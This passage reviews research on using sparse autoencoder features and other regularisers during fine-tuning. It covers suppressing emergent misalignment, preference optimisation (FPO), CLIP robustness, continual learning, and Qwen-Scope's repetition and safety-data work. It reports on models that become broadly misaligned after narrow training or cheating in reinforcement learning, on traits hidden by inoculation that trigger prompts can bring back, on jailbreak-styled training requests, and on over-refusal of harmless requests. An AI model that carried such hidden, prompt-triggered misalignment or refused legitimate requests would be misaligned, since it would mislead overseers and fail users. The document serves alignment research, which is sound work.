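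In a third experiment, the small chat model learned from a politically right-leaning sample of financial advice on Reddit. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its probability of giving a right-leaning answer to unrelated political questions by 13.7 percentage points, compared with 12.3 for the CAFT version and 6.1 for GRASP. The GRASP model also gave more substantial financial advice than the ordinary fine-tune (0.99 against 0.77 out of 5), but the model scored 1.69 before fine-tuning, so every method made it worse at the task.

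### Supplying the unwanted trait during training

Preventative steering goes in the opposite direction from CAFT and adds the unwanted trait to the residual stream while the model trains. The method comes from work on persona vectors by Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), and Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, give the formulas. The experimenter asks the model the same $N$ questions under an "evil" system prompt and a "helpful" one, and keeps the questions on which each prompt has its intended effect. Averaging the residual stream over the answers gives $\bar h_+(q)$ and $\bar h_-(q)$ for each question $q$. The persona vector and the steered stream are

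$$e = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{q} \big(\bar h_+(q) - \bar h_-(q)\big), \qquad \tilde h = h + \alpha e.$$

The added vector already produces the trait during fine-tuning, so the weights need to change less to fit the training data. The experimenter removes the vector afterwards, which should also remove the trait. Unlike CAFT's projection, the added vector doesn't block any gradient, so the weights can still learn the trait. Building the vector requires two prompts and no SAE.

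Inoculation prompting uses a prompt to achieve a similar effect. The developer adds a system prompt such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples, which makes the bad answers unsurprising, and removes it after training. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2025 that this reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90% in reinforcement learning, where the misalignment came from a model learning to cheat on its tasks.

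However, the trait may only be hidden. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models trained this way on insecure code behave well by default but become misaligned under the prompt "You are evil", and to some degree even under prompts about writing code. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) finds the same problem in models trained on a mixture of bad and benign data when the test prompt resembles the bad examples. Riché and colleagues even triggered the trait with prompts that negated the original one, such as "You are not a malicious, evil assistant".

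They suggest that adapters avoid this problem. An inoculation adapter is a LoRA correction trained to produce only the unwanted trait. The experimenter freezes it and attaches it while a separate correction learns the task, then removes the adapter. No prompt can bring the adapter back, so the trait has no obvious trigger. The same argument should apply to CAFT's projection, though it doesn't rule out other kinds of triggers.

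### Penalties on drift and benign data

A developer can also limit how far the model moves. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the new model's next-token probabilities $\pi$ differ from the original model's $\pi_0$, and one can add it to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_0).$$

This needs no idea of what the side effect might be, but it resists wanted changes along with unwanted ones.

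Mixing benign examples into the training data is even simpler. Kaczér and colleagues tried both random examples and selected ones. To select examples, they computed each benign answer's loss under an aligned model and under several deliberately misaligned ones, then chose the answers with the largest relative gap. A misaligned model is least likely to write these answers, so learning them pushes against the misaligned persona. The researchers excluded refusals, which would have dominated the selection and made the model less coherent.

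They compared these methods on the chat model Qwen2.5 7B, which they fine-tuned separately on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice. The table shows averages over the four datasets. The last column gives the share of misaligned answers in the field the model was trained on, where a high value means the method did not interfere with learning the narrow task.

| Method | Misaligned on general questions | Incoherent on general questions | Misaligned in the trained field |
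|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
| Penalty on residual-stream distance | 18.8% | 17.8% | 36.0% |
| Persona vector | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% |
| 5% random benign data | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
| 5% selected benign data | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |

Persona vectors and selected benign data both prevented nearly all the misalignment, but only the benign data left the narrow task intact. This is an advantage if the narrow behaviour stands in for something the developer wants. A developer who had trained on bad medical advice by accident would prefer the persona vector, because it also suppressed the bad advice. Inoculation prompting did poorly here but much better on the 32-billion-parameter version of the model. Most of these scores come from single runs, so the difference between 0.8%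 and 1.0% means little.

The KL penalty and persona vectors also interfered with learning on some harmless tasks. When the model had to learn algebra in which the operator signs had swapped meanings, ordinary fine-tuning reached 30–38% on the versions with swapped signs, but the KL penalty kept the model at 0–1%. The penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese, a language the model barely knew. In reinforcement learning on school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% to 91% without a persona vector but fell to 38% with one at the strength used above. This is probably because the model learns from its own answers in reinforcement learning, and the vector makes those answers worse.

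More recent work adds options but doesn't settle which is best. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) mixes the model's reports about itself into the training data. On GPT-4.1, this worked better than either ordinary benign data or inoculation prompting, but the comparison used only one dataset, and the highest dose used 50% more training examples. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moves the inoculation to an earlier stage of training. This lowered misalignment outside the trained field from 41% to 17%, about as much as inoculation prompting did, but prompting worked better within the field.

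### Comparisons that include features

Riché and colleagues tested CAFT, which Kaczér and colleagues didn't. Each of their nine set-ups teaches a wanted and an unwanted trait together, and both traits can spread beyond the training data. In one, a model learns from reckless extreme-sports advice translated into French. The goal is for it to answer everything in French without becoming misaligned. This test is stricter than checking only whether misalignment falls, because a method that stops all generalisation fails it.

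On average, inoculation prompting and preventative steering gave the best trade-offs among the existing methods, followed by CAFT and then the KL penalty. Inoculation adapters did better than all four. The KL penalty did much worse here than in Kaczér and colleagues' main experiment, probably because this test was stricter. The penalty discourages changes to the model's answers to neutral questions, so it also discourages answering them in French.

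CAFT's one modest success was in three set-ups where a prompt couldn't bring out the unwanted trait before fine-tuning, because the model refused (hate speech), lacked the ability (a cipher), or hadn't learned to follow instructions. CAFT did slightly better there than inoculation prompting, which was among the weakest methods. Preventative steering worked in two of the three.

This was not quite a fair trial of CAFT. Riché and colleagues used only PCA, and took the directions from their inoculation adapter instead of from a model fine-tuned on the task. They removed nothing at layers where the judge approved no component. They also ran only one version of CAFT, but chose the best of several variants of KL in every set-up, and of prompting and steering in four set-ups. The confidence intervals on the averages are wide, so the ranking could change.

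SAE features did better in a method that penalises them without removing them. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, found 20 features in Llama 3.1 8B by much the same search as Wang and colleagues. A feature qualified if steering with it could both cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in a misaligned one. They divided the features into a set $F^+$ that misaligned training strengthens and a set $F^-$ that it weakens, and added this penalty to the fine-tuning loss:

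$$\sum_{i \in F^+} \text{ReLU}\big(a_i(h) - a_i(h^{\text{ref}})\big)^2 + \sum_{i \in F^-} \text{ReLU}\big(a_i(h^{\text{ref}}) - a_i(h)\big)^2 .$$

Here $h^{\text{ref}}$ is the residual stream of a frozen copy of the original model. The penalty on a feature is zero until its activation moves past its original value in the harmful direction. The second sum covers the weakened features that CAFT can't protect.

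Without the penalty, training on bad financial advice raised misalignment from 0% to about 40%. A strong penalty kept it to 2.8%, but 12% of answers became incoherent. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu also froze the layers after the SAE, misalignment was 3%, with little loss of coherence. Penalizing the same 20 features also reduced misalignment when the model trained on other subjects, such as health and legal advice. The average reduction across six subjects was 93%, with a penalty nearly eight times weaker than the one that gave 2.8%. At equal task performance, the penalty reduced misalignment more than persona vectors, inoculation prompting and a KL penalty did. The comparison didn't include CAFT or mixing in benign data, which had done best in Kaczér and colleagues' tests.

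Penalising random features had no effect, and penalising those whose activations had changed most gave only part of the benefit, so the choice of features mattered. Selecting features by steering may therefore explain some of the difference between this result and CAFT's weak result with SAE features, where features are chosen by reading the passages that activate them.

Misalignment gradually returned over further epochs of training, even under strong penalties, and it also returned when the later layers were frozen. A second search, run on the model after misalignment had returned, found new features at the same layer that could also steer misalignment, and penalising both sets together kept misalignment lower. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also saw misalignment rise, from 0.6% after one epoch to 3.3% after two, when they used a labelled direction with their gradient method.

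## Holding features close to a reference model during preference training

A penalty that compares features with their values in the original model, as BLOCK-EM's does, can also serve as a general regulariser, discouraging a model from changing more than its new task requires. *Constrain Alignment with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) tried this in preference training, where a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The method roughly matched the strongest existing one while using about 17% less memory, but it barely improved the answers. Later work on image models found that penalising changes in the raw activations does almost as well as penalising changes in features.

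### Preference training and the KL penalty

For each prompt $x$, the training data contains a preferred answer $y_w$ and a worse answer $y_l$. The older approach first trains a reward model $r$ to score answers, then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\,[r(x, y)] - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before preference training. Without the KL penalty, the trained model could drift towards strange text that happens to score well.

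Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does without the reward model. The objective above has a known solution, in which an answer's reward equals $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt, so DPO can train directly on the pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(u), \qquad u = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}.$$

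Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns $u$ into a probability that the preferred answer is chosen over the other. The loss falls as the model, relative to the reference model, raises the preferred answer's probability more than it raises the other's.

SimPO, a simpler variant, drops the reference model. It compares the average log-probability per token of the two answers and uses a fixed target margin between them. This saves memory, but the loss has no term that keeps the model close to its starting point.

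TDPO instead adds a KL term at every token, using the forward KL divergence, $\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \Vert \pi)$. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this divergence as mode-covering because it pushes the model to keep some probability on every plausible response. TDPO's second version, TDPO-2, was Yin and colleagues' strongest baseline. The extra term takes a lot of computation because it compares two distributions over the whole vocabulary at every position. Gemma 2's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so a 1,024-token text requires about 262 million probabilities from each model.

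### Replacing the token-level KL with features

Yin and colleagues call their method feature-level constrained preference optimisation (FPO). It combines SimPO's length normalisation with TDPO-2's constraint, but measures drift from the reference model in SAE features instead of token probabilities.

The reference model's log-probabilities in DPO's formula reduce to one number per pair, which acts as a margin. After dividing by the answers' lengths, FPO uses

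$$u = \frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi(y_w|x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi(y_l|x) - \gamma_{\text{ref}} - \delta,$$

where $\gamma_{\text{ref}}$ is the first two terms computed with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The last term, $\delta$, is the feature constraint. To compute it, run an answer through both models, encode the residual stream at one layer with a frozen SAE, and average each feature's activation over the tokens. (The paper describes an average, though its formula shows a sum.) Call these averages $\bar a_i$ and $\bar a_i^{\text{ref}}$. Take the $k$ largest features in each model, and let $I$ be the union of the two sets. Then

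$$D(y) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in I} \big(\bar a_i - \bar a_i^{\text{ref}}\big)^2, \qquad \delta = \alpha\beta\,\big(D(y_l) - \text{sg}[D(y_w)]\big).$$

The operator $\text{sg}$ (stop-gradient) treats its contents as a constant during training, so the gradient of $\delta$ discourages feature drift only on the worse answer. Drift on the preferred answer affects how much weight the pair gets, but no gradient pulls those features back toward the reference model. FPO inherits this asymmetry from TDPO-2, and as a result it constrains feature drift less than its name suggests.

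Suppose $k = 2$, and a worse answer has these average activations on four invented features:

| Feature | Reference | Current model | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.00 |
| List | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.25 |
| Sarcasm | 0 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Medicine | 0.4 | 0.3 | left out |

The reference model's two largest features are apology and list, and the current model's are apology and sarcasm. The sum covers all three features, so $D(y_l) = 5.5 / 2 = 2.75$. If $D(y_w) = 0.75$, then with the paper's settings of $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the constraint is $\delta = 0.05 \times (2.75 - 0.75) = 0.10$.

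Suppose the average log-probabilities per token of the preferred and worse answers are −1.0 and −1.4 in the current model, and −1.1 and −1.2 in the reference. Without the constraint, $u = 0.1 \times 0.4 - 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.03$ and the loss is 0.678. With the constraint, $u = -0.07$ and the loss is 0.729. Training can lower this loss by widening the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities or by moving the worse answer's features back towards their reference values.

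### What FPO can cache

The reference model and the answers are both fixed, so the reference model's activations on those answers never change. Training can use activations computed once and stored, without loading the reference model. This wouldn't work in reinforcement learning, where the model being trained keeps writing new answers. TDPO-2's reference values are also fixed, but storing a full probability distribution for every token would take far too much space. FPO stores only one margin per pair and about $k$ feature values per answer.

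The features in $I$ depend partly on the current model, so training may need a reference value that wasn't among the $k$ largest and so isn't in the cache. In the example, sarcasm's reference value is zero, so treating a missing value as zero is correct, but it would be wrong for a feature that ranked third in the reference with a value of 1.9. Storing every non-zero average would avoid this error but make the cache larger.

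Averaging over tokens also discards where in the response a feature was active. If a feature is active on the first sentence in one model and equally active on the last sentence in the other, $D$ is zero, while a token-level KL could be large. Yin and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the KL at a token is at most a constant times the summed squared changes in its features. Their proof concerns single tokens and needs every feature that changed, so it doesn't apply to a loss that averages over tokens first and then keeps only the largest features. Their empirical evidence is more relevant. On 32 sets of responses, the gap in feature drift between worse and preferred answers varied across methods in a similar pattern to the gap in KL divergence.

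### Memory, accuracy and win rates

Yin and colleagues fine-tuned the base versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B on conversations, then trained them on UltraFeedback, a public set of preference pairs. FPO used SAEs with 16,000 features. On the 2B model, FPO used about 17% less memory than TDPO-2 and about as much as SimPO. However, it requires a pass through the data beforehand to fill the cache.

Training accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred answer the higher probability, was 64.1% for FPO, 64.2% for TDPO-2, 63.4% for SimPO and 59.9% for DPO. FPO and TDPO-2 tied on the diversity of their answers. The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred FPO's answers to those of each of the other models. The AlpacaEval 2 figures correct for the judge's preference for longer answers.

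| FPO against | 2B, AlpacaEval 2 | 2B, Arena-Hard | 9B, AlpacaEval 2 | 9B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 54.7% | 53.2% | 51.2% | 53.4% |
| DPO | 51.7% | 51.6% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| SimPO | 51.1% | 51.4% | 50.2% | 51.0% |
| TDPO-2 | 50.9% | 50.6% | 50.2% | 49.5% |

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions and Arena-Hard has 500, so two equally good models could easily score two points away from 50% by chance. The abstract claims an improvement of more than 5% over state-of-the-art baselines, but the only result above 55% is a win rate of 55.1%, not corrected for length, against the model with no preference training. FPO's win rate against TDPO-2 on AlpacaEval 2 falls from 54.0% to 50.9% after the length correction, so most of that lead probably came from longer answers.

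The gains are smaller at 9B. Yin and colleagues suggest that an SAE of the same width decomposes a smaller model more thoroughly, which makes the constraint more accurate. They don't test this with a wider dictionary on the 9B model, and a wider dictionary may also split concepts into narrower features. It may simply be that preference training did less for the larger model, which would make any two ways of regularising it harder to tell apart. On AlpacaEval 2, FPO's advantage over the model with no preference training also shrank, from 54.7% to 51.2%.

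The choice of layer mattered more than these comparisons suggest. FPO worked best with the SAE near the model's output. Yin and colleagues attribute this to layers after the SAE receiving no gradient from the penalty. Penalising more layers lowered accuracy from 64.1% with layer 25 alone to 58.2% with layers 24 and 25, and to 51.4%, close to chance, with layers 0, 12 and 25. CRISP and SASFT both penalised several layers successfully, so adding layers doesn't always hurt. FPO's combined penalty may have been too strong.

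### Constraining only chosen features

Yin and colleagues also applied the constraint to features for particular abilities in Gemma 2 2B. For each ability, they took the 50 features that best matched it on single tokens, then checked those features' average activations on whole datasets. They compared training with the constraint on chosen features to training without it.

| Constrained features | What they measured | Constraint off | Constraint on |
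|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | Successful attacks | 30% | 5% |
| Safety | Successful attacks | 30% | 80% |
| French | Output in French | 80% | 3% |
| Positive sentiment | Positive output | 65% | 5% |

These effects are far larger than any in the main comparison, and the two safety results go in the expected directions. Attacks should succeed less often if training can't strengthen harmful features, and the model should learn less caution if training can't strengthen safety features. The effects were also fairly specific. Constraining the French features left German and Italian output at 45% and 50%, and constraining a feature for the JSON data format cut correct JSON from 46% to 4% while the model still produced other kinds of formatting.

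A constraint that holds features near a reference should preserve what the reference model does, but Yin and colleagues don't report the reference model's own scores. A French output rate of 3% makes sense if the reference model rarely wrote French and training taught it to. If the reference model already wrote French readily, the constraint must have suppressed the features instead of holding them in place. Similarly, the 80% attack rate could be the model's starting rate or a new weakness. The main formula doesn't resolve these ambiguities because it has no separate strength for individual features.

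The targeted runs lack a comparison with random features, which had no effect in BLOCK-EM, or with a direction found by contrasting two sets of prompts. Filtering the preference data would be another obvious way to get less French.

### Whether the penalty needs features

The main experiments don't include an equally simple control, a penalty on the averaged residual stream itself. Gemma 2 2B's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, so storing one averaged vector per answer would take very little space, and training wouldn't need an SAE. Another method could cache the reference model's probabilities for only its most likely tokens at each position and use them to compute an approximate KL. Either method could save about as much memory as FPO.

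In an appendix, Yin and colleagues added a KL term to SimPO. This version reached 63.6% training accuracy, compared with 64.1% for FPO. On AlpacaEval 2, its length-corrected win rate was 50.6%, slightly above FPO's 50.2%, and its uncorrected win rate was 50.8%, below FPO's 51.8%. These win rates appear to be against TDPO-2, which scores exactly 50% on both measures. If so, FPO's uncorrected win rate against TDPO-2 is 51.8% here and 54.0% in the main results, a larger difference than most of the differences between methods.

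A method for image models includes the missing control. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, worked with CLIP, which matches images to text and can classify images without training on the specific task. Fine-tuning CLIP on the photo collection ImageNet improves its accuracy there, but can reduce it on sketches and other unusual images. Write $\Delta h$ for the change in an image's vector since before fine-tuning and $\Delta a$ for the change in its feature activations. Their method, SAE-FT, adds

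$$\lambda_1 \lVert \Delta h - W_{\text{dec}}\Delta a \rVert_2^2 + \frac{\lambda_2}{N} \sum_{i:\, a_i^{\text{ref}} = 0} \lvert a_i \rvert .$$

The first term penalises any change that the dictionary can't express. The second penalises activity in features that were inactive on the same image in the original model, but lets features that were already active grow or shrink. In one case, the original model misclassified a pirate ship as a schooner. After fine-tuning, the pirate-ship feature had become stronger than the schooner feature, which was still active.

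| Method | ImageNet | Average of four altered test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3% | 59.1% |
| L1 penalty on $\Delta h$ | 82.8% | 64.3% |
| L2 penalty on $\Delta h$ | 82.8% | 64.5% |
| PCA-based penalty | 82.6% | 64.5% |
| SAE-FT | 82.9% | 64.6% |

On the altered test sets, SAE-FT improved on ordinary fine-tuning by 5.5 points and the L2 penalty by 5.4. Morelli and colleagues call the advantage over direct regularisation marginal. SAE-FT did better on wildlife photographs from unfamiliar locations, scoring 38.1 against 34.7 for L2, though its runs had a standard deviation of 1.6. The two tied on satellite images. SAE-FT also kept more of the original features active (78% against 67%), so it may be the better choice for inspecting what changed.

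### Giving each feature a budget

Feature regularisers have also spread to continual learning, in which a model learns several tasks in turn and tends to forget the earlier ones. *SAE-FD* (2026) stores activations from earlier tasks and trains the model to keep matching them in feature space. Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Features*, instead allow each feature to drift by a set amount before any penalty applies. Let $d_i$ be a feature's average absolute change from the original model on the current task, and let $m_i$, between 0 and 1, measure how much the task uses the feature. The version that stores no old data adds

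$$\frac{\beta}{N}\sum_i (1 - m_i)\max(0,\, d_i - \varepsilon_s)^2 + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_i \max(0,\, \varepsilon_p m_i - d_i)^2 .$$

The first sum penalises features that the task doesn't use if they drift further than $\varepsilon_s$. The second penalises features that the task does use if they move too little, because a model could otherwise avoid forgetting by learning nothing. In a single-run ablation on Gemma 2 9B, the first sum alone raised the average final score across eight tasks from 0.351 to 0.480, the second alone to 0.385, and both together to 0.538.

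A second version also stores residual-stream vectors from 200 examples per earlier task and penalises drift on them. Like SASFT, it uses pre-activations. Each feature's budget is proportional to how much its pre-activation normally varies. The table gives average final scores over three runs on TRACE, a sequence of eight varied tasks, and MedCL, a sequence of ten biomedical tasks.

| Method | Gemma, TRACE | Gemma, MedCL | Llama, TRACE |
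|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.379 | 0.482 | 0.556 |
| Penalty on changing important weights (EWC) | 0.524 | 0.477 | 0.564 |
| Feature budgets, no stored data | 0.539 | 0.501 | 0.575 |
| *SAE-FD* | 0.565 | 0.519 | 0.597 |
| Feature budgets, stored data | 0.559 | 0.620 | 0.601 |
| Separate LoRA correction per task (O-LoRA) | 0.627 | 0.509 | 0.602 |

Feature budgets without stored data beat EWC in all three columns, but on TRACE with Gemma the gap is within one standard deviation. They take up 197 KB per task, compared with 6.5 GB for EWC. With stored data, feature budgets lead by a large margin on MedCL. On TRACE they roughly tie with *SAE-FD* but take about a third of the time per training step. O-LoRA, which doesn't use an SAE, scores higher than either on TRACE with Gemma, but it adds parameters with every task.

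Ning and colleagues argue that features let them protect one task without freezing another, which is hard with weights because each weight serves many concepts. That explains why features might beat EWC, but the tables don't include a penalty on the raw residual stream. This comparison would be useful because L2 did well on CLIP, and the version with stored data already keeps the vectors the penalty would need.

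### Keeping a classifier away from unwanted features

Other papers use SAEs in preference training without a reference penalty. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) uses SimPO's loss to train an adapter that steers features, and *SparseRM* (2025) builds a reward model from SAE directions before applying DPO. *DSPA* (2026) chooses which features to steer based on the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

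A reward model is essentially a classifier, and it can learn to rely on the wrong evidence, such as an answer's length. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Regularization with Sparse Autoencoders for Controllable LLM-based Classification*, tried to prevent this in classifiers that take a language model's internal vector as input. They trained an SAE on general text, then fine-tuned it on the task's data so that features that had never activated on that data could learn what the others missed. They had a language model judge, using written guidelines and the passages that most activated each feature, whether the feature should bear on the task. They then trained the classifier with a loss that penalised similarity between the classifier's weights and the directions of the unwanted features.

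If the classifier's score is $w \cdot h$ and $w$ is at right angles to a feature's direction, adding more of that feature doesn't change the score. Wu and colleagues also want to block indirect routes, such as a hiring model that isn't given an applicant's gender but infers it from the name "Alice". The penalty can help here only to the extent that the directions for the name and for gender overlap. If they are at right angles, the classifier can still use the name.

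Wu and colleagues report better generalisation in detecting toxic messages, modelling human preferences and diagnosing disease. Their method trains only the classifier, so the language model can't drift away from the dictionary, which makes the setting considerably easier than FPO's. An earlier method in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) removed unwanted features from a classifier outright. The researchers tested it on guessing professions from biographies in which gender predicted the profession perfectly, and judged 55 features irrelevant to the task.

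### Training a model to suit its SAE

A regulariser can also make the model itself easier for an SAE to describe. *SAE regularization produces more interpretable models* reports training a language model and its SAEs together from the start, with the SAEs' reconstruction and sparsity losses added to the model's own loss. The model could lower the reconstruction error just by shrinking its activations, since halving every vector cuts the squared error to a quarter. The experimenters therefore scaled that error by the size of the activations.

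The model had four layers and a 64-dimensional residual stream, and it learned to predict Shakespeare one character at a time. After training, the experimenters discarded the SAEs and fitted new ones, so that any improvement had to come from the model's weights. They repeated this with ten pairs of models. At a given sparsity, replacing the activations with their reconstructions usually did less damage in the regularised models. At layer 3 the benefit was less reliable, and the regularised model sometimes did worse.

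The regularised models also predicted text slightly better, perhaps because the extra loss reduced overfitting on such a small dataset, but stronger regularisation made prediction worse. Training an SAE at every layer alongside the model adds a lot of computation, and according to the post, the technique is unlikely to become popular except where interpretability matters most. Adapting a finished model to a frozen SAE with LoRA, as in the work mentioned in the opening section, should take much less computation.

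Better reconstruction doesn't guarantee that people can understand the features. A model under this pressure might pack several concepts into one feature, which would improve both sparsity and reconstruction while making the feature harder to name. The experimenters saw no sign of this in the features they worked with, but they didn't measure it.

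## Using features to generate training examples

Researchers can also use features to shape the training data instead of the loss. The main examples come from Qwen-Scope, the set of SAEs that Alibaba's Qwen Team released in May 2026. The team steered a model into endless repetition and penalized those outputs during reinforcement learning, and repetition fell sharply. Training on safety examples written to activate chosen features also helped, but only by making the model refuse fewer harmless requests. Researchers have also used features to select examples from existing datasets, with mixed results.

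Qwen-Scope covers every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, which range from 1.7 to 35 billion parameters. Its dictionaries have between 32,000 and 128,000 features and use TopK with $k$ set to 50 or 100.

### Features for good and bad repetition

Language models occasionally get stuck repeating the same passage. To find the features involved, Qwen Team collected responses that had looped spontaneously. For each repeated token, they compared feature activations at its first and last occurrence. Comparing a token with itself helps rule out features that merely respond to particular words. The features whose activations rose most stayed high throughout a loop and near zero in ordinary responses. Suppressing them reduced repetition, and amplifying them made normal responses loop.

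Qwen Team decided against a penalty like SASFT's because these features are also active when a user asks for something to be repeated, so a penalty would discourage both kinds of repetition. The features were highly active even when a model copied out the options of a multiple-choice question, although the team had expected harmless repetition to involve different ones. The team didn't measure how much harm a penalty would do. A reward suits this problem better because it scores the whole response, so it can punish a loop and leave a requested quotation alone.

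### Steering one response into a loop

The Qwen Team first tried steering the model towards better responses and reinforcing them, but this didn't work. Steering alone couldn't produce correct answers to problems that needed several precise steps. It could also make the text less fluent, and the model might then learn to write that way. Bad behaviour is easier to induce, and clumsy wording matters less in a response the model is learning to avoid.

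Like the language slips in the GRPO experiments, endless repetition is too rare to appear in most groups of responses. Qwen Team's method puts one loop in every group. They built it on DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and for each prompt it works as follows:

1. Sample $G-1$ responses from the current model as usual.
2. Sample one more while adding the repetition feature's decoder direction to the residual stream at every step, $h' = h + \alpha d$.
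3. Give each response $i$ a reward $r_i$, and compare it with the rest of the group:
$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$
4. Update the weights with the usual DAPO objective, which makes responses with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely.

Suppose seven normal responses are correct and get a reward of 1, while the steered one loops and gets 0. The steered response then has an advantage of $A = -2.65$, and each of the others has 0.38. Without the steered response, all the rewards would be equal and the group would have no effect on training, so adding it also reinforces the correct answers. But if all seven normal responses are wrong and get 0, the looping response needs a reward below 0 for the group to discourage repetition.

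### Repetition fell, with mixed side effects

The Qwen Team tested the method on Qwen3 1.7B, 8B and 30B-A3B after supervised fine-tuning. During training, they measured how often the models looped on about 10,000 held-out prompts. With the method, the rate dropped sharply early on and kept falling to a very low level in all three models, while ordinary DAPO reduced it only modestly.

The table shows the change in benchmark scores, in points, when they added steered responses to ordinary DAPO.

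| Benchmark | 1.7B | 8B | 30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | −0.16 | −0.15 | +0.80 |
| Translation (Flores) | +1.62 | +0.42 | −0.03 |
| Common sense (HellaSwag) | +0.94 | +1.12 | −0.32 |
| Logic (LogiQA) | −1.24 | 0.00 | +0.37 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | +0.32 | −1.46 | −1.04 |
| Multilingual mathematics (MGSM) | +5.88 | +1.44 | +4.76 |

Performance in mathematics improved on every model, and the other 15 changes average almost exactly zero. The models may have looped less often in long calculations or benefited from the extra reinforcement of correct answers. Qwen Team didn't investigate the cause.

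Instruction following is the most worrying result because the original IFEval includes prompts that ask the model to repeat the request before answering. If the training had also suppressed harmless repetition, this score would probably fall. It did fall on the two larger models, but the drops are small and could have other causes. A separate score for the prompts that ask for repetition would help show whether the training suppressed it.

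The experiment compared this method only with ordinary DAPO. An experimenter could also make looping responses without an SAE, by copying the last sentence of a normal response 50 times or by reusing loops that the model had produced by itself. The experiment is good evidence for adding rare failures to the training data, but it doesn't show that features are the best way to produce them.

Steering towards good responses may still be worth pursuing. *Activation-Space Exploration for Visual and Textual Reasoning with RLVR* (2026) divides each group evenly between normal responses and responses steered in several directions, and a verifier checks all of them. It also reweights the tokens in the loss, which Qwen Team's published algorithm doesn't do. The full method raised the average on one set of six benchmarks from 50.3 with plain GRPO to 55.7, and on another from 45.5 to 48.6. Against Dr.GRPO,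 a stronger variant, the gains were 2.7 and 0.9 points. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) also uses steering in GRPO, for questions too hard for the model without a hint.

### Writing safety data for missing features

Qwen Team also used features to decide which new examples to write. The idea builds on work by Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, who measured a dataset's diversity by the share of relevant features it activates. If $F_{\text{anchor}}$ is the set of relevant features active somewhere in a large reference corpus and $F_{\text{data}}$ the set active somewhere in the training data, coverage is

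$$\text{FAC} = \frac{|F_{\text{data}}|}{|F_{\text{anchor}}|}.$$

Their method finds the missing features and has a language model write examples that activate them. They report a correlation of 0.95 between coverage and performance. A model trained on 2,000 of these examples did about as well on AlpacaEval 2 as one trained on 300,000 examples from MAGPIE, an existing synthetic dataset. They also found that features guided the writing better than clusters of ordinary embeddings did.

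Qwen Team adapted this to safety training, which has to teach a model to refuse harmful requests but answer harmless ones that look similar. They worked with Qwen3 8B and an SAE of about 65,000 features at layer 30:

1. Have a language model rate each feature's description for its relevance to safety. Among the relevant features, find those that no example in a seed dataset activates.
2. For each missing feature, write a direct request based on its description, then rewrite the request in the style of a jailbreak.
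3. Label the request as harmful or harmless, and write a refusal or a helpful answer to match.
4. Run the request through the model and keep the example only if the intended feature is active.

The new examples activated 99.74% of the target features. The same number of real examples, or of synthetic examples written without targets, activated far fewer. The fourth step nearly guarantees this result because it discards every example that doesn't activate its target feature. How models behave after training on the data is a better test.

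Qwen Team fine-tuned the model on 50,000 general instructions plus different amounts of safety data from WildJailbreak, a public dataset. In two runs, the team replaced half of an 8,000-example safety set with synthetic examples.

| Safety data | Successful attacks | Harmless requests refused | Safety accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 3.5% | 61.75 |
| 8,000 real | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75 |
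| 40,000 real | 16.5% | 43.0% | 70.25 |
| 120,000 real | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75 |
| 200,000 real | 24.0% | 19.0% | 78.50 |
| 4,000 real, 4,000 random synthetic | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00 |
| 4,000 real, 4,000 feature-driven | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75 |

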